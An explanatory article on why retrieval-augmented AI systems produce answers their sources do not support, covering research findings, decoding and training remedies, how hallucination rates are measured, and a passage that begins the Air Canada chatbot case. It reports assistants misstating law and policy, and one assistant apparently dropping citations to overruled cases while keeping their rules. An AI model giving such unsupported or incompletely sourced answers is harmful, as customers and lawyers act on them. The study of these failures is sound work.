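Newer models still depart from documents that conflict with well-known facts, as Gemma 4 31B did more often than not in a 2026 test by Zhang, Peng and colleagues. The 4% to 7% in *ClashEval* is consistent with that result because it covers true documents and questions that the model had got wrong without them. That figure is closer to the case of a shop with an accurate page.

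In the legal test, one answer probably followed outdated law from the model's training data instead of the retrieved text. The researchers asked when the "undue burden" standard applies in abortion cases. Ask Practical Law AI answered as if the standard were still in force, although the Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. All three articles it cited discuss the change, and one has the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title. The model had probably seen decades of writing about the old standard in training and much less about its end.

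### Facts from different passages or people run together

An answer can take every element from the documents and still combine them wrongly. In *Bragg v. Linden Research*, the court noted that the company behind the online game *Second Life* had announced it would recognise players' intellectual property. Westlaw reported that the court had recognised it. In another answer, Lexis+ AI stated a rule on searching cars from a case called *Arturo D.* and cited *People v. Lopez* in support. *Lopez* is the decision that overturned *Arturo D.*

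Shared names cause similar problems. *Who's Who* (2024) builds a test from Wikipedia articles on people or things with the same name. The model is given an article on each and a question about a property they all have, such as date of birth, so a good reply has to keep the answer for each one separate.

Models may also answer with a name that fits the question, regardless of what the passage says about it. In a 2022 experiment summarised in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024), Chen and colleagues altered passages so that they no longer supported an answer. The models mostly still gave the name that appeared in the passage.

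A developer can label each passage with its subject, author, date and status, and restrict the search to the right product or person. Someone has to create and update the labels, and longer prompts cost more. Labels can also make errors harder to catch. Westlaw marks overruled cases with a red flag, and Magesh and colleagues suspect that its assistant suppressed citations to flagged cases after the model had written the statements citing them. That would leave the overruled rule in the answer without the citation a lawyer needs to check it.

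### The passage gets lost among other text

One Practical Law article explains that federal law prohibits people under domestic violence restraining orders from possessing firearms. It then adds that the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, has held this law unconstitutional. Asked about the Fifth Circuit specifically, the assistant answered "Yes", such a person can be prohibited from buying a gun, and cited the article. It had reported the general rule and dropped the exception that the question was about. (The Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit in June 2024, so the answer later became correct, though the article did not support it.)

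Extra documents make such omissions more likely. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude Opus four additional documents per question, chosen for their similarity to it. Accuracy fell, and the models more often gave an answer that matched neither the main document nor their own earlier reply. However, they copied errors from the main document less often. Five documents is few by current standards and both models are from 2024, so this is only modest evidence about today's long prompts.

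The usual remedy is to give the model fewer, better-ranked passages and to keep a rule and its exceptions in the same passage. But a system that supplies three passages instead of ten will more often leave out the one needed to answer the question.

### The model builds on its own earlier error

Chat products normally send the earlier conversation back to the model with each new question. Suppose the returns assistant has invented the free returns label and the customer asks how long the label is valid. The prompt now contains the shop's page, which doesn't mention labels, and the assistant's own confident statement that they exist. The model is likely to respond with an invented number of days.

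The best available evidence comes from comparing parts of the same answer. Hu and colleagues, who traced the sentence about sesame milk back to its sources, studied answers from small Llama models. They found that unsupported fragments depended more on text the model had just written, and less on the supplied passages, than supported fragments did. They suggest that the model produces an unsupported factual phrase the way it normally produces connecting words, which depend mostly on the rest of the sentence. But the pattern may also arise because a fragment with no basis in the passages has little to depend on except the model's own text.

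A false statement in the prompt does not always mislead a model. In the legal test, the products did best on questions with false premises, and Lexis+ AI and Westlaw often corrected the user. Those premises came from users, though, and a model may respond differently to its own earlier mistakes.

A developer can run a new search at every turn and remove unsupported statements from the history before sending it back to the model. This requires checking each answer before the next question arrives. Deleting the whole history would be simpler, but then the model would lack the earlier turns needed to interpret "it" in a question like "How long does it last?"

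### Evidence from inside the network

A model's answers alone can't show whether it failed to find the passage in its prompt or found it and then wrote something else. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish the two cases by examining the internals of Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model.

The model processes each token through a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, including any in a supplied document. Some, called copying heads, mostly carry a token's content forward unchanged. Feed-forward networks then transform the result, and earlier research suggests that they hold much of the model's parametric knowledge. Both parts add their output to a running vector, which the model uses to compute the probabilities for the next token.

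Sun and colleagues gave each part of the model a score. For each attention head, they averaged the vectors of the 10% of document tokens it attended to most. The head's context score is the cosine similarity between this average and the vector of the token being processed.

They converted the running vector into next-token probabilities just before and just after a feed-forward network, and measured how much the two sets differed. A large difference means the network added a lot of its own information.

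In RAGTruth's annotated answers, 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads had lower context scores when the answer was hallucinated than when it was truthful. The heads with the clearest differences tended to be copying heads. Feed-forward networks in the later layers added more in hallucinated answers than in truthful ones. A closer analysis suggested that the heads usually attended to the right part of the document and that the model lost the information afterwards.

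The researchers then added noise to the copying heads' attention and amplified the late feed-forward networks. Both changes disrupted the model's predictions of truthful answers much more than the same changes elsewhere, so these parts matter for grounded answers. It is less certain that ordinary hallucinations arise the same way, and the researchers call their scores proxies that may not be exact. They used only three Llama models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

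They also built a method to reduce hallucinations as the model generates text. It combines the two scores for each token and, if the result passes a threshold, multiplies the copying heads' output by a number above 1 and the late feed-forward networks' output by a number below 1. In an evaluation judged by GPT-4o, this reduced hallucinations somewhat.

RAGLens, a detector that Xiong and colleagues presented in December 2025, uses the same kind of internal signal. A sparse autoencoder, which is a second network, converts the model's internal vectors into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name. RAGLens takes each feature's highest value anywhere in the answer, keeps the features most informative about whether people marked the answer as hallucinated, and adds up their separate effects.

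In Llama 3.1 8B, one such feature is active on unsupported numbers and times, such as "at the age of 34" when the document gives no age. Another is active on important words that come from the document, and it lowers the predicted risk.

Researchers usually measure detectors by AUC, the chance that a random hallucinated answer gets a higher risk score than a random supported one. Random guessing scores 0.5. On Llama 2 7B's answers in RAGTruth, RAGLens scored 0.84 and the detector of Sun and colleagues scored 0.75. When Xiong and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B to reason about whether answers were faithful, it scored 0.48, no better than chance. A detector trained on the same model's internal features scored 0.88. The model evidently contains information about unsupported statements that its written judgements don't reflect.

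Using that information to fix answers is harder. In one test, Llama 2 7B revised its answers after a warning from RAGLens. Two people checked 45 answers and found that the share with hallucinations fell from 71% to 62% after a general warning, and to 56% when the warning pointed to the suspicious words. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a commercial model does not have.

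### Raising the document's weight while the model writes

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed a method called context-aware decoding, which changes only how the software picks each token. It runs the model twice, once with the document in the prompt and once without it, and combines the raw scores (logits) that the model gives each candidate token:

new score = (1 + *a*) × score with the document − *a* × score without it

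The setting *a* controls the strength of the adjustment, and *a* = 0 gives ordinary output. The formula favours tokens that the document made more likely and penalises those the model would have produced anyway.

Suppose a shop's page sets a 14-day limit on returns, but the model has mostly seen 30-day limits. With made-up scores and only two candidates, the calculation looks like this:

| | Score for "14" | Score for "30" | Probability of "14" |
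|---|---|---|---|
| Without the page | 0.0 | 3.0 | 5% |
| With the page | 2.0 | 2.5 | 38% |
| Combined, *a* = 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 | 68% |
| Combined, *a* = 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

The page makes "14" much more likely, but "14" becomes the most likely token only after the adjustment. If a document has no effect on a token, its two scores are equal and the formula leaves the score unchanged, since (1 + *a*)*s* − *as* = *s*.

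In one of the researchers' examples, a document lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but LLaMA still answers that the country has won two. On questions with names swapped by Longpre and colleagues' method, context-aware decoding with *a* = 1 raised LLaMA 30B's accuracy from 9.6% to 37.7%. On ordinary questions, the same decoding lowered the accuracy of FLAN-T5 11B, a Google model already trained on that question set, from 85.5% to 82.5%.

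The method has to run the model twice for every token, and it needs raw scores for the whole vocabulary. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) uses the same comparison to check finished text, flagging sentences whose probability hardly changes without the documents. This works least well for short factual answers, which a model can often give from parametric knowledge whether or not the document supports them.

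Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, published in April 2026, take a simpler approach. They add a bonus δ to the score of every token that appears in the supplied text. In one version the bonus is fixed. In another it grows with *D*, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much the text changes the model's next-token probabilities:

δ = δ_min + (δ_max − δ_min) × *D*

A third version gives larger bonuses to tokens that seem more relevant at that point in the answer. Three annotators rated its output 4.31 out of 5 for faithfulness, compared with 3.82 for context-aware decoding.

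The results for Llama 3 8B on question answering show the trade-off. AdaCAD, in the second row, is a version of context-aware decoding that sets the strength of the adjustment automatically.

| Method | Accuracy when the text agrees with parametric knowledge | Accuracy when they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | 66.8% | 58.5% |
| AdaCAD | 48.4% | 86.5% |
| Context-Fidelity Boosting, third version | 73.4% | 32.4% |

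The bonus doesn't lower the score of a memorised answer, which probably explains the last figure. It can even raise that score if the text also contains the memorised answer. In one example, the text reports that a 2012 survey measured the Great Wall of China at 21,196 kilometres, "much longer than the previously believed 8,850 kilometers". Ordinary decoding gave 8,850. The new method gave the right figure and also mentioned the old one, but a fixed bonus raises the scores of both numbers' tokens. A returns page that mentions 14 days for electrical goods and 30 days for everything else would pose the same problem.

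Researchers are still revising these methods. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026), Tao and Agrawal try to keep the adjustment from making answers worse. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (November 2026) proposes another variant.

### Training on altered documents

Training can also teach a model to prefer the supplied text. In *Faithfulness-QA* (April 2026), Ju, Wang and Zhang released 99,094 examples for this purpose. Their software finds the name, place, date or number that answers a question, picks a replacement of the same type from a bank of 76,953 entries, and substitutes it throughout the passage. In a text on Lourdes, for example, "Kiyomori" replaces Saint Bernadette Soubirous as the person to whom the Virgin Mary appeared, and "Kiyomori" becomes the correct answer.

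Ju and colleagues have not yet trained a model on the collection, so nobody knows how much it helps. Its quality is also uneven. Replacing "Chicago" with "Amritsar" throughout one passage produced the "Amritsar White Sox". In another printed example, the answer is "Sri Lanka" but the passage still reads "Maldives". The researchers checked 200 examples automatically and found no faults, but all 200 came from the half of the collection that does not include the Sri Lanka example.

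### When closer adherence makes answers worse

All these methods depend on the document being right. In the example above, if the shop has extended its limit to 30 days but nobody has updated the page, context-aware decoding raises the probability of the wrong answer from 38% to 88%. A model trained on thousands of passages with invented names learns to repeat whatever a passage contains, including its errors. The models in *ClashEval* often repeated a passage's errors without such training.

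The legal tools also made this mistake with genuine documents. In a trial run before the main test, Lexis+ AI relied on *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a decision that no court had overturned. That decision describes the undue burden standard from an earlier case that the Supreme Court has since overruled. Lexis+ AI repeated the description and got the law wrong. Following the text more closely would not have helped, because it was the wrong source for a question about current law.

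Whether a model should follow a document, and how closely, depends on the source. Following the text closely makes more sense for a shop's own returns page, if staff keep it current, than for web pages written by strangers.

### Quotation, fixed text and people

A shop that cannot change how its model computes probabilities can still change the model's instructions. A common instruction is to copy out the relevant sentence first and then answer from it. Ordinary software can check that the quotation appears on the page, and the customer can compare it with the answer. Quoting also puts the rule next to the answer, which may help if models rely heavily on recent text. However, it makes replies longer, and the model can still quote selectively, as in the accurate but misleading reply about the kettle bought in a sale.

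Stricter versions force the model to copy from the source as it writes. Ju and colleagues point out that this suits only answers that appear word for word in the text. Copying would not help a customer who asks for the last day to return a kettle, because that date has to be calculated.

In the safest design for terms that bind the shop, such as refunds, prices and guarantees, the model only identifies the subject of the question, and the software displays a paragraph that staff have written and approved. The assistant can't invent a returns label in that paragraph, but it can still choose the wrong paragraph. Staff have to write and update the texts, and customers get a general rule when they might have wanted a direct answer about their kettle.

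The shop can send questions that no approved paragraph covers to an employee, who can look up facts missing from the page and make exceptions. This is slow and loses much of the saving that led the shop to install an assistant. Lawyers using the research tools face a similar choice. Magesh and colleagues observe that they can either check every statement and citation by hand, which takes much of the time the tool was meant to save, or rely on answers whose error rate the vendor has not disclosed.

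## Measuring how often answers go beyond their sources

If a vendor has not disclosed an error rate, anyone who wants one has to measure it. The standard procedure is to split each answer into claims, compare each claim with the supplied context, and report the share of claims that the context does not support. The result depends on how the tester counts failures, who or what checks the claims, and which documents the test includes.

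### Counting claims or counting answers

Suppose the returns assistant tells the customer with the unopened kettle, "You can return it within 30 days if you have the receipt, and the refund will arrive within a week." The shop's page supports the time limit and the receipt requirement but doesn't mention when refunds arrive. One of the three claims is therefore unsupported, but a tester who counts whole answers would record a failure rate of 100%.

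A language model usually splits the answer into claims. In Yu and colleagues' tool, the model receives one sentence of the answer at a time, with instructions to keep negations, quantities, dates and words like "may". It doesn't see the source, because the source might influence how it words the claims. A second model checks each claim against overlapping blocks of 25 sentences from the source, then against the whole source. The check against the whole source helps with claims whose evidence is scattered, like the seven-day extension of the free trial. On one set of answers, it raised the share of bad answers found from 66% to 72%.

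How the answer is split also affects the result. When the model read the whole answer before splitting it, a larger share of the tool's alarms were correct, but the tool missed more bad answers.

If each claim fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that an answer with *n* claims contains at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For *p* = 2% and ten claims, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

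| Claims in the answer | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 50 | 64% |

Failures are not independent, because one missing passage can cause several claims in the same answer to fail. If 100 answers have ten claims each and 2% of the claims fail, there are 20 failed claims. These could all be in two answers or spread over 20, so the share of answers with a failure could be anything from 2% to 20%.

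Bouke gives counts for two collections of answers that people or software had already labelled. The last column shows the formula's result for an answer of average length, which is 2.7 sentences in the first collection and 4.9 in the second.

| Collection | Sentences unsupported | Answers with an unsupported sentence | Answers expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TofuEval, meeting summaries | 18% | 35% | 43% |
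| RAGBench, answers to questions | 26% | 45% | 78% |

Part of the gap between the last two columns comes from differences in answer length, but failures also seem to cluster, especially in the second collection.

A rate per answer is closer to what a customer experiences, because one invented refund date can spoil an otherwise accurate reply. It also penalises long answers, so it is awkward for comparing models whose answers differ in length. A rate per claim avoids that problem, but a model can lower it by padding its answers with safe statements, such as repeating the customer's question. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that either rate would be zero for a summariser that copied out the article.

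### Classifiers and judge models

Checking claims by hand is slow. In one study described below, two postgraduate students needed about ten hours to check roughly 120 claims against academic papers. Most tests therefore use a program instead.

One kind is an entailment classifier, a small model trained to score how well a source supports a statement. The best known is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) from Vectara, a company that sells retrieval systems. Its scores run from 0 to 1, and Vectara counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. The open version has 110 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a large chat model.

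The other common checker is a judge model, a general language model instructed to decide whether the source supports the text. It needs no special training but takes more computing power to run. In Bouke's tests, a judge model was more accurate than a simple comparison of each sentence's probability with and without the documents, but it used about 47 times as much computing power.

Tamber and colleagues, most of whom worked at Vectara, compared checkers on four collections of human-labeled summaries. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad summaries a checker catches and the share of good ones it passes. Guessing gives 50%. One of the collections, FaithBench, is deliberately hard. It contains ten models' summaries of each of 75 articles, chosen because existing checkers disagreed about them.

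| Checker | Average over four collections | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM (open version), whole summary | 65.8% | 52.6% |
| HHEM (open version), claim by claim | 67.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o, whole summary | 77.4% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o, claim by claim | 73.0% | 65.3% |
| o3-mini, whole summary | 75.0% | 68.8% |

HHEM was among the checkers used to choose the FaithBench articles, which partly explains its score there. GPT-4o, used as a judge with the same prompt as in the table, was also among them and had the same disadvantage. Splitting summaries into claims helped HHEM but lowered GPT-4o's average, although the prompts for the two GPT-4o rows also differed.

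The researchers then built FaithJudge, in which the judge model grades each FaithBench summary after being shown the other nine summaries of the same article, with the passages that people had marked as unsupported and their reasons. This raised the balanced accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini to 84%. With more examples, the model caught more hallucinations and wrongly flagged only slightly more good summaries.

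FaithJudge can only be used where people have already annotated answers to the same source, so it suits a fixed test for new models. A search engine could not use it on live answers, since every question brings up different pages. A shop with a single returns page might be able to use it, because staff could label some past answers about that page and show them to the judge, but the experiments did not cover new questions about a source that already had annotated answers.

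The measured rate also varies with the judge. Tamber and colleagues had three models each judge the same set of responses, which included 511 from each model. The judges were always given annotated examples.

| Model tested | Hallucination rate with o3-mini as judge | With Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge | With Llama 4 Maverick as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10% | 6% | 14% |
| o3-mini | 13% | 6% | 18% |
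| Llama 4 Maverick | 21% | 14% | 22% |

Gemini ranked o3-mini narrowly ahead of itself, and the other two judges ranked Gemini first, so there is little sign here that judges favour their own answers. The order of the models hardly depends on the judge, but o3-mini's hallucination rate is three times as high under the strictest judge as under the most lenient, so a ranking from such a test deserves more trust than the percentages.

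### Errors in the human labels

All these accuracy figures assume that the human labels are right. The most widely used labels come from *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of six models' responses to questions, news articles and business data. The annotators had degrees in English, communications or similar subjects and were paid $25 an hour. Two annotators independently marked the unsupported words in each response, and a third review followed if their markings differed considerably. The annotators also classified each marked passage as a contradiction or an unsupported addition, and as evident or subtle.

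*Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that, among the 5,767 responses in the question-answering part, the share with at least one passage marked by annotators ranged from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for the smallest Llama 2 model. The models date from 2023, and the annotators seem to have missed many passages they should have marked.

Yu and colleagues had a language model recheck the 2,675 responses in RAGTruth's test portion. Its judgments differed from the original labels on 1,546 of them (58%). Two of the researchers reviewed each of these cases and settled their disagreements by discussion. The revised labels mark 1.68 times as many responses as hallucinated, and 3.1 times as many passages. RAGTruth++, an earlier re-annotation of 408 responses, had raised the number of marked passages from 86 to 865.

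Some of the errors found in 2026 are clear but easy to overlook. One source reported that an illness had affected 100 people (95 passengers and five crew), and the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". In another case, the model changed a plaintiff's name from "Joe Doe" to the more familiar "John Doe". Whether other passages count as errors depends on how strictly one reads them. One response called Turkey "a common route" to Syria when the source only called it the easiest place to enter from. Generalisations like this make up 39% of the new passages, so part of the increase comes from a stricter standard for borderline cases.

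The researchers were also testing their own detector against labels they had revised. They reviewed only flagged responses, so errors that both the model and the original annotators missed stayed in. However, a random check of 70 unflagged responses found the labels more than 98% accurate. Their work is strong evidence that the original labels miss real errors, but the factor of 1.68 is less certain.

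Missing labels distort checkers' scores, because a checker that finds an unlabeled error is marked as raising a false alarm. They can also affect training. Tamber and colleagues mention that the open version of HHEM was trained partly on RAGTruth's original labels. That may help explain HHEM's results in the tests by Yu and colleagues, although they used Vectara's commercial service.

| Labels | Hallucinated responses that HHEM caught | HHEM's alarms that were right |
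|---|---|---|
| The 2026 re-annotation | 61% | 89% |
| RAGTruth++ | 27% | 100% |

The ratio of alarms to truly bad responses equals the share of bad responses caught divided by the share of alarms that were correct. HHEM would therefore have reported about 68% of the true hallucination rate in the first set (0.61/0.89) and 27% in the second, so its rates are too low on such material.

A newer collection, TRIVIA+, was designed to cover long documents better. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) presented it in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* at the ACL conference in July 2026, and report that it has the longest supplied contexts of any such collection. Annotators label each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary, and supported and supplementary sentences count as faithful. Chen and colleagues found that after two rounds of training, single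 annotators were right about 77% of the time. When two agreed on a label, it was right 89% of the time. A perfect detector scored against one annotator's labels would therefore seem to be wrong on up to 23% of sentences.

Chen and colleagues tested current detectors on TRIVIA+ and similar collections. A basic judge model was competitive with more elaborate methods, but all fell well short of the best possible score. Detectors also did worse when given labels with realistic mistakes. These results are a reason for a company to start with a simple judge model and spend the remaining money on careful labels.

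### Vectara's leaderboard and FACTS Grounding

Vectara has published language models' hallucination rates since 2023. It gives each model a set of articles to summarise, runs HHEM on every summary, and reports the share of summaries that score below 0.5. One unsupported detail can therefore make a whole summary count as a hallucination. Articles that a model declines to summarise don't count towards its rate, so Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model summarised.

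In late 2025 the company replaced its test. These are some of the new rates:

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 | over 10% each |

Rates were much higher than on the old test, mainly because of the documents. The old set had about 1,000 articles with a median length of 217 words. The new one has over 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens, and about half are difficult texts such as medical and legal material or a manual for configuring a chip. Vectara reports that rates rise with both length and difficulty.

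The increase is not evidence that models got worse, partly because longer summaries are more likely to fail Vectara's test, in which one unsupported claim fails the whole summary. Vectara's instructions let a summary run to 20% of the original's length, which is 43 words for a 217-word article and 1,000 words for a 5,000-word one. If 1% of claims fail independently, a summary with three claims has a 3% chance of failing and one with 30 claims has a 26% chance. A model's score could therefore get much worse even if its error rate per claim stayed the same. The new instructions also tell models "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge", and HHEM may make more mistakes on long texts.

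It is also unclear how much the gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the more capable Gemini 3 Pro would matter to a reader, because Vectara's measure doesn't distinguish a false addition from a true one, or a wrong drug dose from a misplaced adjective. Vectara's measure has little in common with the rate from AA-Omniscience, which measures how often a model guesses without documents.

Vectara sells access to HHEM and a program that corrects hallucinations, and the announcement of the new test ends by advertising both. The company gains if customers believe that hallucinations are common and that HHEM finds them. But its own researchers published HHEM's poor results on FaithBench. They also compared rankings of FaithBench's ten models with a ranking based on the human labels. Tamber and colleagues report that, of the 45 possible pairs of models, Vectara's leaderboard put 16 in the wrong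 order and FaithJudge put six.

FaithJudge now has its own leaderboard. On the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest hallucination rate, 6.26%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 6.65%, GPT-4.1 at 11.94% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 16.05%. These averages combine very different tasks. An experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated on 18 of the 72 FaithBench articles but on only one of 139 questions with retrieved passages. The test also leaves out RAGTruth sources on which none of the original six models had hallucinated, which probably makes the rates higher than in everyday use.

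Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark tests answers based on long documents. According to Tamber and colleagues, it combines the verdicts of three judges from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, because a judge might favour its own answers. Google later published a wider set of FACTS tests, some involving web search, and a Google model led the rankings at launch. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* advises scepticism when a company runs a test in which its own models compete, but credits Google with documenting its methods, accepting other companies' models and keeping some questions private. Private questions make it harder to train a model on the test, but a company can still design the test around what its models do well.

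### Checking cited sources on the open web

The tests so far supply the document. In February 2026, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, published a test in which the model has to name its own sources. It has 950 opening questions:

- 250 on law, mostly from Magesh and colleagues' test of legal research tools
- 250 on research papers, half of them little cited
- 250 on medical guidelines
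- 200 on programming

Another model generates the user's two follow-up questions in each conversation, and every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

A judge model extracts claims from the answers, searches the web and opens the cited works in full, including PDFs. It checks that each cited work exists and supports the claim, and counts the claim as a hallucination if either check fails. One answer stated that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation was correct, but the SimpleQA paper requires answers that do not change over time, so checking only that the paper exists would have missed the error.

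Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checks them for made-up packages and functions and fails the whole answer if it finds any. The table gives failure rates for some of the systems in the paper, from the lowest average to the highest. "Search" means the model could search the web.

| System | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
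| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5 nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% | 85.1% |

The averages mix two units, because the first three columns count claims and the programming column counts answers. Excluding programming, the two systems with search have rates of 30.6% and 45.7%, a much wider gap than in the table's last column. All of these models have successors.

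Search eliminated most of the made-up references. On the research questions, it cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share of claims whose content the source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues suggest that failures remained because the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, and because GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedias.

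In the three subjects with citations, rates rose as conversations went on. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers, which supports the idea that models build on their earlier errors. In programming, rates fell, probably because the follow-up questions became narrower.

To test the judge, two postgraduate students independently checked ten answers to research questions, with just over 120 claims.

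| Comparison | Agreement on whether the reference is right | Agreement on whether it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| The judge with the students' agreed labels | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| SAFE, an older checker that reads only search snippets | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The judge agrees with the students nearly as often as they agreed with each other. But at 87.9% agreement, it still differs from them on about one claim in eight, and the sample is small and limited to one subject. The judge could easily cause a difference of two or three percentage points between systems, but not the gap between 30% and 60%.

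### Whether these tests only measure obedience

Fan and colleagues object to tests like Vectara's, which check an answer only against a supplied document. They argue that these tests are closely tied to whether a model follows the instruction to use nothing else, and so may not cleanly measure its tendency to hallucinate. If a model told to summarize using only the article adds Jean-Claude Juncker's first name, it has broken the instruction but hasn't made anything up.

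FaithBench can be used to test this objection, because its annotators separated harmless additions from other faults. They called an addition "benign" if it was missing from the article but supported by general knowledge, and "unwanted" if it contradicted the article or had no support anywhere. If the objection explained most failures, most faulty summaries would be labeled benign. Tamber and colleagues give each of the 750 summaries the worst label that a majority of annotators chose.

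| Worst label | Summaries | Share of faulty summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 396 | 72% |
| Questionable | 67 | 12% |
| Benign | 84 | 15% |
| No fault | 203 | |

Only 15% of the faulty summaries had a benign addition as their worst fault. The articles were unusually hard and the models date from 2024, so the proportions may differ for other articles and models. Newer models store more knowledge, so a larger share of their additions should be true.

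The re-annotation of RAGTruth supports the same conclusion. Yu and colleagues attributed 25% of the newly marked passages to mistakes with numbers or logic, and 8% to prior knowledge overriding the source text. The error by the model that wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew" is better described as a mistake in reporting the source than as disobedience.

The objection is stronger when the supplied text lacks the answer. In such cases, the models that Zhang and colleagues tested sometimes answered correctly from parametric knowledge, and a score that counts those answers as hallucinations does measure obedience.

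HalluHard has the same problem. It tells models to cite sources, and its judge checks only claims that have a citation. The judge therefore misses false statements without citations, and it counts true statements with the wrong citation as hallucinations. Without search, a model also has to recall which paper contains which detail, and getting that wrong is a different error from misreporting a document in its prompt.

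Counting true and false additions separately would be a better measure of how readily a model invents facts than a test that only checks whether its statements are supported by the supplied context. The context-only test suits a shop that tells its assistant to answer only from the returns page, because the shop wants to measure how well the assistant follows that instruction.

### Using a checker as a live filter

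A company can also run a checker on each answer before the customer sees it. Yu and colleagues spent only about one cent per answer with GPT-4o mini as the judge. But because most answers are fine, even a low false-alarm rate means that the checker flags many good answers.

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are ungrounded, and a checker catches 80% of the ungrounded answers and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

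| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Grounded | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags, or 30%, are right. In general, if a share *p* of answers is ungrounded and the checker flags a share *s* of those and a share *f* of the others, the share of its flags that are right is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

With the same checker, this share depends heavily on how common bad answers are.

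| Ungrounded answers per 1,000 | Flags | Flags that are right | Ungrounded answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 107 | 7% | 2 |
| 50 | 135 | 30% | 10 |
| 200 | 240 | 67% | 40 |
| 500 | 450 | 89% | 100 |

A published figure for the share of a detector's flags that are correct can mislead, because it depends on how common bad answers were in the test set. On the FaithBench summaries that people had labelled either "unwanted" or free of faults, FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 bad ones and 27 of the 203 good ones. That means 92% of its flags were right, but two-thirds of those summaries were bad. If it flagged bad and good answers at the same rates on a service where 5% of answers are ungrounded, only about a quarter of its flags would be right.

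The filter in the example still helps. If the shop withholds every flagged answer, the share of answers reaching customers that are ungrounded falls from 5% to 1.2%, or 10 in 865. But the shop also withholds correct answers from 95 customers, nearly one in ten. It could instead have the model try again, or send flagged answers to an employee, who would read 135 answers instead of 1,000. But an employee who finds that seven in ten flags are false may start approving flagged answers without much thought.

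Running a second checker on the flagged answers would remove many false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 32 of the 40 correct flags and about 10 of the 95 false ones, so more than three-quarters of the remaining flags would be correct. The shop would then miss 18 ungrounded answers instead of 10. Two judge models are likely to make mistakes on the same sentences, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

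The shop can't tell from the flags how many bad answers get through. It has to check unflagged answers by hand, and a lot of them, because only 10 of the 865 are bad. A random sample of 100 would miss all 10 about 29% of the time.

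## False statements made to customers and the public, and how courts treated them

Some ungrounded answers get past a company's checks and reach people who act on them, or harm the people they describe. A few of these cases have gone to court, and the rulings include details that companies rarely publish. Classifying an error as a contradiction, an unsupported addition or a repetition of a false source requires knowing what text the system had when it answered. In several of the best-known cases, the company never disclosed that text.

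### Air Canada's bereavement fares

On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died in Ontario, Jake Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website. Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on the ticket. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the site, which said that passengers could not apply after travelling.

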